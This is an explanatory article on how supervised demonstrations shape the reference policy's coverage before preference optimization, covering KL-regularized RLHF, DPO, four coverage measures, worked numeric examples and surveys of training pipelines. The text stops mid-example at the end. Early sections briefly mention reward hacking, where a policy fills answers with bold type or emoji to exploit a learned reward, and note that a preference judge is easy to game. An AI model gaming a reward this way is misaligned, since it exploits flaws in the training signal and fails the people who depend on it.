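# How supervised demonstrations change the coverage of the reference model before preference optimization

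## The reference policy and what it means for it to cover a response

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses written by a person or a stronger model. Preference optimization trains it further on comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt someone judged better. This mostly reinforces responses that the model already produces often enough to appear in a comparison. Because the demonstrations make some responses more likely and others less likely, they partly determine what preference optimization can achieve. Researchers discuss this dependence under the name of coverage, but they use the word in several senses, and a result about one sense may not hold for another.

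Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons are usually used because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response to imitate. Their running example is a prompt asking whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer.

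### From comparisons to a penalized objective

A language model, seen as a policy π, gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). To turn comparisons into a training signal, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])).

If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred about 95% of the time. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward on a prompt.

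Developers can fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. But a reward model that has seen few comparisons has errors, and hard optimization tends to exploit them. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward is higher for them. The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref:

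J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero only when the two policies agree. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. (Notation varies: Zhao and colleagues write 1/η for β, and Liu and colleagues write τ.)

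This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The proof takes one line. For each prompt the objective rearranges into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that a high reward raises a response's probability only relative to its probability under the reference. For two responses to the same prompt, the ratio of their probabilities under π* is their ratio under the reference multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). A response with probability zero under the reference would therefore keep probability zero, whatever its reward.

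*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels in any comparison. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using an objective that still includes the reference policy.

### Three jobs, usually one checkpoint

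In this scheme, training starts from the reference policy's weights, people compare responses sampled from it, and the KL penalty measures distance from it. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model serves all three purposes. InstructGPT followed the same pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on labelers' demonstrations, continued training from the resulting model, and penalized divergence from it at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still describes the reference as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning.

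The mathematics doesn't require one checkpoint to fill all three roles, and developers do split them. The easiest role to give to another model is generating the compared responses. For the preference stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers paired responses from a different model, Qwen3 32B, with worse ones. The preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, came from a large pool of models, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Rafailov and colleagues faced a milder version of this split when they reused a public preference dataset and could not get the SFT model behind it, so they built a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

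The reference policy can also change during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that alignment in practice almost always uses the initial SFT model as the reference, whereas classical proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, measures each step from the previous iterate. Some training runs reset the reference to a more recent policy partway through, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses this practice. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out the objective for several references at once.

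The split matters for coverage because each job can fail separately. The policy that supplies the responses determines which ones ever receive a label, while the anchor determines how far the penalized optimum can raise them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the first point explicit in analyzing learning from a fixed dataset, where it uses the coverage of whichever language model the responses came from.

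### Support in the strict sense and in practice

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. By that definition, a language model covers every finite response. Its last step is a softmax, a function that turns any finite scores into strictly positive probabilities, so every token has some chance at every position. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this observation. Strict support therefore can't be used to distinguish a good reference policy from a bad one. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens can bring zeros back, which is why the paper defines success under a stated decoding procedure.

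The reference model can fail to cover a response within a sampling budget. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, then n independent samples contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is far below 1/n, a correct answer will almost never appear, which for training has much the same effect as if the model could not produce one. Seeing no correct answer in 64 samples is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with s as high as 4.6%, so it does not show that s is negligible.

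Coverage is better measured by the total probability of all equally good answers than by the probability of one exact string. A 500-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has a probability of only about 10⁻²³ as an exact string, yet the model clearly covers it. The "target response" in the example below therefore stands for a set of equally good answers.

### A worked example

Suppose that, for one prompt, the target response has reward 1, every other response has reward 0, and β is 0.1. The ideal optimized policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the target by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026, whatever those odds are. This example compares two references, one that gives the target a probability of 0.000001 and one that gives it 0.01.

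| | Reference gives the target 0.000001 | Reference gives the target 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target under the ideal optimized policy | about 2% | about 99.6% |
| Chance that 64 samples from the reference contain it | 0.0064% | 47% |
| Average number of samples until it first appears | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The weaker reference causes two problems that need different fixes. Even perfect optimization with the true reward for every response would raise the target's probability to only about 2%, because any further increase would add more penalty than reward. A real training run would rarely get that far, because only about one in 15,600 batches of 64 responses would contain the target.

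Halving β to 0.05 raises the target's probability under the ideal policy to 99.8%, but the chance of seeing the target in 64 samples from the reference stays at 0.0064%. If someone instead takes the target from another model and adds it to a comparison by hand, its reward becomes known, but with β back at 0.1 the ideal policy still gives it only 2%. Raising the target's probability under the reference to 0.01 increases both its chance of being sampled and its probability under the ideal policy, which is the basic case for training on demonstrations before the comparisons begin.

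The example treats responses as unrelated, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so reinforcing one shifts the probabilities of others. A target that never appears in a batch can become more likely because similar responses did appear, but it can also become less likely.

### Four measures of coverage

For all four measures in use, a smaller number means better coverage.

The coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability that a target policy gives a response and the probability that the reference gives it:

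C_cov = max π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) take the penalized optimum π* as the target policy. They informally describe the coverage coefficient as the number of responses one must draw before a high reward turns up by chance, and they use it in their lower bounds on the resources training requires. In the worked example, the coefficient is about 21,600 for the weaker reference and just under 100 for the stronger.

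Using π* in the numerator limits how large C_cov can be. If rewards are never negative, the formula for π* multiplies any probability by at most exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward, so C_cov cannot exceed 22,026 in the example. If the reference gave the target a probability of one in a trillion, C_cov would still be about 22,026, because π* would also give the target a very low probability. If the numerator were instead a policy that always produces the target, the coefficient would be a trillion. A reported value of C_cov therefore means little unless the reader knows which policy is in the numerator.

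*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage without a target policy, as the average over prompts of 1/π(optimal responses), where the denominator is the total probability of all responses with the highest reward. For a single prompt, this is the expected number of draws until an optimal response appears, which is 1,000,000 and 100 for the two cases in the example. In Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the chance that none of the N is optimal is at most the response coverage divided by N.

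The coverage profile, Cov_N, comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. It is the share of a target policy's responses that the model underweights by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N = P[ π_target(y|x) / π_model(y|x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from the target policy.

N acts as a sampling budget. For tasks where a response either succeeds or fails, Chen and colleagues show that how far Best-of-N falls short of the target policy, with a number of samples proportional to N, depends on Cov_N. KL divergence from the target policy to the model is the mean of the logarithm of the ratio in brackets, while Cov_N measures the tail of the same distribution. Two models can have the same mean but very different tails, and the tail determines whether sampling can find rare good answers. Cov_N also has the most developed theory of any coverage measure on how imitating demonstrations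 changes it.

A made-up set of 100 prompts shows how far the measures can diverge. Each prompt has one optimal response, and the reference gives it a probability of 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.000001 on the last. Against a policy that always answers optimally, C_cov is 1,000,000 because it is a worst case. Response coverage is about 10,000 because it is an average, which the one bad prompt dominates. The coverage profile, Cov_N, is 1% at N = 1,000. Someone who wants a model that handles 99 prompts in 100 would find the coverage profile informative and the other two measures needlessly alarming, but the alarm would be justified if they cared about the last prompt.

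The data-coverage constant, D², belongs to another family. Zhao and colleagues define it over pairs of candidate reward functions, R and R′. It is the smallest number for which

[R′(x,y) − R(x,y)]² ≤ D² · E_ref[(R′ − R)²]

holds for every pair of functions and every response that the reference can produce. The expectation on the right runs over prompts and responses from the reference. If D² is small, two reward functions that nearly agree on typical samples must nearly agree everywhere, so ordinary samples are enough to learn the reward. For comparisons the definition uses a variance in place of the mean square, because comparisons leave the level of reward on each prompt undetermined.

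D² therefore concerns whether samples reveal the reward function, and it can be small even when good responses are very unlikely. Suppose first that each response's reward could be anything, regardless of the others. Then only the target itself provides information about its reward, and D² is at least a million for the weaker reference. Now suppose that every candidate reward is a multiple of one known feature, that ordinary responses score 0 or 0.5 on this feature in equal numbers, and that the target scores 1. D² falls to about 8, however rare the target is, because ordinary responses already reveal the multiplier. The reward is now easy to learn, but the target is as hard to produce as before. Zhao and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming an oracle that computes the optimized policy exactly from any given reward function.

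Kim and colleagues use a related idea, comparing how widely two policies' responses spread across a set of features. They point out that this number may be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. A theorem that assumes only "good coverage" in this feature-based sense makes a weaker assumption about the reference than one that assumes a small C_cov.

### Pass@k, on-policy sampling and verifiable rewards

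Experimental papers rarely report any of these four quantities. Calculating C_cov and Cov_N requires the probabilities of a target policy that is usually unknown. Papers commonly report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the questions in a benchmark. In the worked example, the stronger reference has a pass@64 of 47%.

Two models can differ greatly in pass@1 but very little in pass@k for large k. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, while the model it started from answered 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%. The starting model already covered the correct answers, and training made it produce them far more reliably.

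On-policy sampling draws training responses from the current policy, with a new batch after each update. Offline methods use a fixed set of responses, often sampled from the initial reference. An on-policy learner's coverage therefore changes as it trains. If early updates raise the target response's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance that the next 64 samples contain it rises from 47% to 96%, which gives later updates more examples of it to learn from. If the probability started at 0.000001, the samples would almost never contain the target, so this process would seldom get started.

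A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. Current pipelines often combine such rewards with preferences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that starts with SFT, then runs reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, then adds stages for following instructions and using tools, and ends with a preference reward. The preference stage comes last because a judge of open-ended quality is the easiest of the recipe's rewards to game. The Olmo developers instead used DPO before verifiable rewards.

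Many of the recent experiments on coverage use verifiable rewards, since pass@k is easy to measure when a program can check the answers. We can only infer how their results apply to human comparisons. The sampling arithmetic carries over, because a response has to be sampled before it can win a comparison or pass a test. The learning signal differs, however. With a reward of 0 or 1, a batch without a correct response contributes nothing to the basic policy-gradient update, as Huang and colleagues note, whereas two mediocre answers still produce a preference label, which may carry information about answers better than either. Poor coverage might therefore do less harm with comparisons than with tests. But while a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how probable the proof was, a learned reward is least reliable on the kinds of response that were rare in its training comparisons. A rare response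 that scores well may therefore be a discovery or an error in the reward model.

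## Why pipelines train on demonstrations first

The practice of training on demonstrations before comparisons is older than most of the coverage theory described above. The papers that established it give several reasons, and only one is strictly about coverage.

### How the practice developed, 2020–2023

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Many Reddit users had already summarized their own posts under the label "TL;DR", so the researchers didn't need to commission demonstrations. They filtered about three million of these posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned a model on them. This model wrote the first summaries for people to compare, and both the policy and the reward model started from its weights.

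"Learning to summarize from human feedback" argues mainly against stopping at imitation, rather than for starting with it. Imitation penalizes an invented fact no more than a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

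*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of a pretrained model that could not produce the wanted responses at all. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and asked it to answer questions by issuing commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser ignored any other text, but each invalid attempt still used up one of a limited number of actions. The model could write an answer only after quoting at least one passage. A pretrained model could not use the browser, they explain, "since it does not know the format of valid commands". They therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser before collecting about 21,500 comparisons between model-written answers.

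Suppose that a model has 100 attempts to issue commands and needs at least three valid ones, such as a search, a click and a quotation, to complete an answer. If each attempt is valid with probability 0.001, independently of the others, about 0.015% of episodes contain at least three valid commands. If the probability is 0.1, 99.8% do. The demonstrations only have to make valid commands common enough for the model to produce complete answers that people can compare, even if it still browses poorly.

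WebGPT's best version used no reinforcement learning. It drew 64 answers from the model trained on demonstrations and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, which suggests that the demonstrations had already taught the model to produce very good answers, but not reliably. Newer models still face the same barrier. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on search tasks without prior SFT made correctly formatted output rarer, and attributes this to the model lacking the basic behavior that the training needed.

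For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* presents these answers as examples of the behavior the labelers wanted, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following an instruction. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and most of the responses came from models trained only on demonstrations.

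After one pass through the demonstrations, the SFT model began to give less probability to held-out demonstrations, which were good answers it had not seen. The researchers trained it for 16 passes anyway, because both the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. They were therefore selecting for the quality of the model's typical answer, not for whether it gave some probability to every good answer.

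Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, come closest to stating the coverage argument outright. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, but they started with one trained only to be helpful, which usually complied. They had this assistant answer a harmful request, criticize its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, which gave about 731,000 rewritten answers. They then added two ordinary helpful answers for each of 135,296 other prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole set. A model therefore wrote the demonstrations, although people had written many of the prompts.

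They write that the main purpose of this stage was to change the distribution of responses "to reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the reinforcement learning that followed. They also thought that using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied, which would help exploration, but they did not measure this. The comparison models in the same paper, which learned from human feedback, skipped this stage and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

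By 2023, researchers were recreating the demonstration stage even when they had no demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred responses from a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues, and used the result as their reference model. They wanted to reduce the mismatch between this reference and the unavailable model that had written the responses. They can't have done it to improve exploration, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing during training. The preferred responses are weaker evidence of quality than ordinary demonstrations, since each only had to be judged better than one alternative.

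### Four reasons for the same stage

For coverage, pipelines train on demonstrations first to make the wanted response likely enough to appear in a sample. WebGPT's browser commands and the exploration argument in *Constitutional AI* are both examples of this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives a recent example with models that translate questions into database queries. On some questions, a model almost never produces a correct query. The developers sampled 16 responses to each question and built demonstrations for the questions the model never solved.

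Demonstrations can also make comparisons more informative by raising the typical quality of the model's answers. If a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and gibberish otherwise, its coverage matches that of the stronger reference in the earlier worked example, but a labeler comparing random pairs would be choosing between two pieces of gibberish about 98% of the time. Conversely, comparisons between competent answers can be informative even if the model never produces an excellent one.

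Another reason is to train the reward model on the kinds of response that the policy will produce. Bai and colleagues used one SFT model both to generate the pairs and to start reinforcement learning. They suspected that this would help because the policy's responses would then resemble the reward model's training data, at least early on. This benefit depends on the match rather than on the quality of the responses, so a developer could also get it by sampling pairs from the pretrained model and starting reinforcement learning there. The match weakens as the policy changes, but developers can restore some of it by collecting new comparisons from later policies, as OpenAI did for a minority of InstructGPT's data.

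Finally, the SFT model is a sensible anchor for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep it near responses like those the reward model was trained on. If the anchor were the pretrained model, the KL term would penalize the policy for every way a helpful answer differs from ordinary web text. An SFT anchor removes much of that penalty. The anchor also affects coverage, because the penalized optimum multiplies the anchor's probabilities by a factor that increases with reward. But a model can be a sensible anchor for everyday answers and still give a rare, excellent one almost no probability.

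These reasons do not always apply together. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of Rufus-Air, the Amazon recipe, Chang and colleagues used automatic checks and set the weight of the KL penalty to zero. That stage therefore had no human comparisons to improve, no learned reward model to match and no KL anchor. They still trained the model on demonstrations first, partly so that the checks could parse its answers and partly so that some of those answers would be correct.

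### What each stage does to the other's objective

Demonstrations can make a response easier to sample only if the model is trained on them before sampling starts. Order also matters because the later stage can undo some of the earlier stage's gains. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both orders.

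When reinforcement learning follows SFT, their theorem concerns the SFT loss, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. They assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, that rewards are bounded, and that SFT has reproduced the distribution of demonstrated responses exactly. They also take reinforcement learning to reach the exact penalized optimum, with the SFT model as reference. The SFT loss then rises by

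C₁(β) = E_x[ log Z(x) − (1/β) · E_demo[r(x,y)] ] ≥ 0,

where E_demo averages over the demonstrated responses to a prompt. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents.

Suppose that half the demonstrations for a prompt have reward 1, the other half have reward 0, and β is 1. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's split from 50–50 to about 73–27, which raises the supervised loss by 0.12. The loss rises because the policy now favors the better demonstrations, which was the purpose of the second stage. More generally, if a model fits its demonstrations perfectly, any change to its output distribution worsens the fit. The theorem shows that the two objectives conflict, but not that the final model is worse for its users.

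Niu and colleagues show that SFT lowers the reward when it follows reinforcement learning. They assume that reinforcement learning has reached a local peak of the reward, around which the reward falls by at least λ for each unit of KL divergence. They also assume that SFT then moves the policy by an average KL divergence between a and A, where a > 0. The reward therefore falls by at least aλ.

That conclusion follows mostly from the assumption about the peak, which is a strong one. Training with a KL penalty stops short of the highest reward by design, so nearby policies will usually score better. A weaker result in the same paper does not assume a peak, and it limits the possible improvement without ruling it out. If SFT moves the policy by an average divergence of at most B, the reward can rise by no more than R_max·√(2B), where R_max is the largest absolute reward.

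The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains 10,657 English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. The reward was +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. When reinforcement learning followed two passes of SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations jumped and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, the reward dropped sharply once SFT began. The model finished with an average reward of 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), compared with 0.385 (about 69%) before any training. Training on correct labels would normally improve a classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of this decline comes from the order rather than the particular setup.

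Even so, the loss matters less in the usual order, where preference optimization worsens the model's fit to its demonstrations. Few developers care about that fit for its own sake. Training on demonstrations last instead lowers the reward, which is normally the goal.

Developers sometimes return to imitation after reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers evaluated them after reinforcement learning, then ran SFT to close the gaps they had found, using 330 billion tokens for the largest model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, alternated the two methods twice, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models. Its second round of SFT used the best outputs of the model from the preceding round of reinforcement learning. Imitating a model's own best answers should change it only slightly,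 and probably toward higher reward, so the peak assumption describes that case poorly.

### The demonstration stage in 2026

The demonstration stage has grown since InstructGPT. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air on 9.01 million examples, about 700 times as many as InstructGPT used, containing 27 billion tokens of response text. They took all the examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, had generated many of the responses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an even larger stage for an open NVIDIA model, with 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens followed by 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens. That is about 70 billion tokens, including prompts, if every sequence was full.

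The purpose of SFT has also grown. Chang and colleagues wanted consistent formats, the ability to handle long conversations, and "broad coverage" of chat, mathematics, science, coding and tool use. By coverage they mean the range of tasks, not the probability of good responses. They argue separately that SFT makes good responses likely enough for sparse rewards to have early successes to reinforce. But they reject the idea that SFT is merely a warm-up, and their results support them. Before any reinforcement learning, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for the finished model released by the base model's developer. Their model did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scoring 68.2% against 73.9%.

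The model's success rates after SFT also affect which problems later stages use. Before reinforcement learning on reasoning, Chang and colleagues removed prompts they had never seen the model solve, along with those it solved more than 80% of the time. For coding, they kept problems that the model had failed in all four trial attempts, because training would draw 64 responses to each. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 92% of the time, but it has a 73% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 64 attempts.

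## How much coverage a set of demonstrations creates

The coverage case for training on demonstrations rests on a short argument:

1. The demonstrators produce the target behavior with some frequency.
2. Maximum likelihood training, which seeks the model that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, produces a model that covers the demonstrators.
3. Therefore the model covers the target behavior.

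Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood covers the demonstrators. They assume that the demonstrators show the target behavior often enough, as does *TailSFT* (2026), a paper on filtering demonstrations. For a particular set of demonstrations, either the conditions of the proof or this assumption can fail.

### A model that only counts

The simplest learner keeps a separate tally for each prompt. If a prompt has A possible responses and n demonstrations, the learner gives each response the probability

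(count + 1) / (n + A),

where the count is the number of times the demonstrators gave that response. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning that starts from imitation, derives this formula from maximum likelihood with a small penalty on very low probabilities. Without the penalty the formula would be count/n, and any response missing from the demonstrations would get probability zero.

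With 1,000 possible responses and no demonstrations, each response has a probability of 0.1%. After 100 demonstrations of one response, its probability rises to 101/1,100, or about 9.2%, and the average number of samples until it appears falls from 1,000 to about 11. Every other response falls to about 0.09%, so the demonstrations slightly worsen the target's coverage if it is one of those.

This learner carries nothing over from one prompt to another. If the 100 demonstrations answered 100 different prompts, each demonstrated response would rise only to 2/1,001, or 0.2%, and responses to new prompts would stay at 0.1%. A pretrained network, by contrast, starts with a prior that already favors fluent, relevant responses, and it uses the same weights for every prompt, so a demonstration on one prompt changes its responses to others. A few thousand demonstrations can therefore change its behavior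 on prompts without demonstrations, but we can't predict by counting how much it will change, or whether a particular undemonstrated response will become more or less likely.

### How the demonstrators' success rate enters

Suppose that the demonstrators answer every prompt correctly 10% of the time. Take as the target a policy that gives only their correct answers, in the same proportions. It gives each correct answer ten times the probability that the demonstrators do. Chen and colleagues' chain rule for coverage then yields

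Cov_N(target, model) ≤ 10 · Cov_{N/10}(demonstrators, model).

N/10 appears because a model that underweights a correct answer 1,000-fold relative to the target underweights it 100-fold relative to the demonstrators. The multiplier of 10 allows for the worst case, in which every response the model underweights is correct. If the model underweights 0.5% of the demonstrators' responses at least 100-fold, those responses could make up 5% of the correct answers. Even then, the model would be useful, because their analysis of Best-of-N sampling implies that about 9,200 samples would bring it within 6 percentage points of the target's success rate.

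Both requirements become stricter when the demonstrators succeed less often. If they were right only 1% of the time, the same 5% guarantee would allow the model to underweight at most 0.05% of their responses by a factor of 10. The success rate must also hold on each prompt. Demonstrators who always solve a tenth of the prompts and never solve the rest also average 10%, but they give the model no correct answer to imitate on the prompts they never solve.

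### What a bound on KL divergence can guarantee

The most direct way to prove that a model covers its demonstrators is to show that the KL divergence from them to the model is small. This direction of the divergence charges the model for omitting things that the demonstrators do. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

If the KL divergence is 0.5, for example, the model underweights at most 8.5% of the demonstrators' responses by a factor of 1,000 or more.

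*Demonstration-Regularized RL* bounds the divergence that remains after behavior cloning, the name for SFT in reinforcement learning. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

KL(expert ‖ clone) ≲ S·A·H / N^E.

N^E is the number of expert demonstrations, H is the number of steps in each, S is the number of states in which the expert might have to act, and A is the number of actions available in each state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and H is the length of the response. The divergence is a sum over the H steps, averaged over the expert's demonstrations. The paper has a matching lower bound, so no analysis could improve this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

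The bound is useful for showing that doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound on the divergence, but it is a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect. With 10 states, 5 actions, 4 steps and 20,000 demonstrations, S·A·H/N^E is 0.01, but the full bound, with its constants and logarithms, is about 23 at 95% confidence. For language, S is also far too large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings. If the expert's log-probabilities are a linear function of d known features, a second version of the bound replaces the number of states with d. The same paper bases its guarantees for later reinforcement learning on these bounds.

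Both versions still grow with H. The divergence does too, because the KL of a response is a sum over its tokens. An average of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens. At N = 1,000, the inequality above would then limit the uncovered share to 169%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%.

### Why coverage can be good when KL is large

Coverage does not necessarily worsen as responses get longer, even when KL divergence does. Suppose a model reproduces the demonstrators exactly on 99% of prompts and has a KL divergence of 1 per token on the other 1%. Its average KL divergence is 1 for 100-token responses and 10 for 1,000-token responses. In both cases, the model misses at most 1% of the demonstrators' responses, because coverage measures whether the model misses a response, not by how much.

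Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Most of the graphs (94%) had only one valid path, but 5% required a rule too hard to learn from the data. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of graph layers, while coverage stayed about the same.

The simplest example has one prompt and two possible responses. Suppose the demonstrators give the rarer response 0.1% of the time. A set of 100 demonstrations has a 90% chance of omitting it, in which case maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of what the demonstrators do, so Cov_N is 0.1% for every N. With many thousands of demonstrations, the rare response would appear often enough for the model to estimate its frequency to within a factor of two. For any number of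 demonstrations n, the uncovered share is at most a small multiple of 1/n.

That is reassuring only if the rare response doesn't matter. If the rare response is the target, the model doesn't cover it at all. The chain rule doesn't help either, because it multiplies the 0.1% by 1,000.

### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues' main theorem generalizes the two-response example. It assumes realizability, which means that some model in the class under training reproduces the demonstrators' distribution exactly. For N of at least 8, the maximum likelihood model then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

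Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) · min_ε [log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [log 𝒩(c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, c is a constant, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class has log-probabilities within ε of those of at least one of them. A richer class has a larger 𝒩 and needs more demonstrations. The term with 1/log N shrinks as the sampling budget grows. The other term accounts for behavior so rare that the demonstrations may have missed it, and it depends only on a coarse count of the models.

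The proof uses the large drop in log-likelihood that severe underweighting causes. Suppose a model underweights 5% of the demonstrators' responses by a factor of 1,000. About 50 of 1,000 demonstrations will be such responses, and each lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least 6.9 compared with the true distribution, or about 345 in total. To still have the highest likelihood, the model would have to make up this loss by assigning the other 950 demonstrations a higher likelihood than the true distribution does. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the size of the loss.

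Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on response length, but earlier work had already achieved that. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the squared Hellinger distance between expert and clone, which stays finite even when KL is infinite. For a finite class of |Π| models and n demonstrations, the bound is 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.34%, which implies that the clone underweights at most about 0.7% of the expert's responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. Chen and colleagues' addition is that the bound improves as N grows, though only modestly, because raising N from 10 to 1,000 only triples log N.

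Response length can also matter again under less favorable conditions. For one class of models with very many features, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many tokens in a response are hard to predict from those before them. These may be a small fraction of ordinary text, but if every token is hard to predict, the number needed grows with length. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can do worse as responses get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

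In another respect, the theorem is stricter than many tasks require, because it concerns whole responses. On a problem with a checkable answer, the model needs only the right answer, which it can reach by different reasoning. The uncovered share of final answers is never larger than the uncovered share of whole responses, and can be much smaller.

### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

The theorem applies to the end of training and does not imply that coverage improves along the way. In another graph experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer on graphs with four valid paths each. The demonstrator always chose one of the four, following one rule on 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule on the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the necessary calculation was too difficult for the model to learn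 during fine-tuning.

The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved until partway through, then worsened as the model favored the more common rule. Both measures predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

An idealized calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has learned both rules but can't tell which one applies. It could follow each rule half the time, or follow each as often as it appears in the data.

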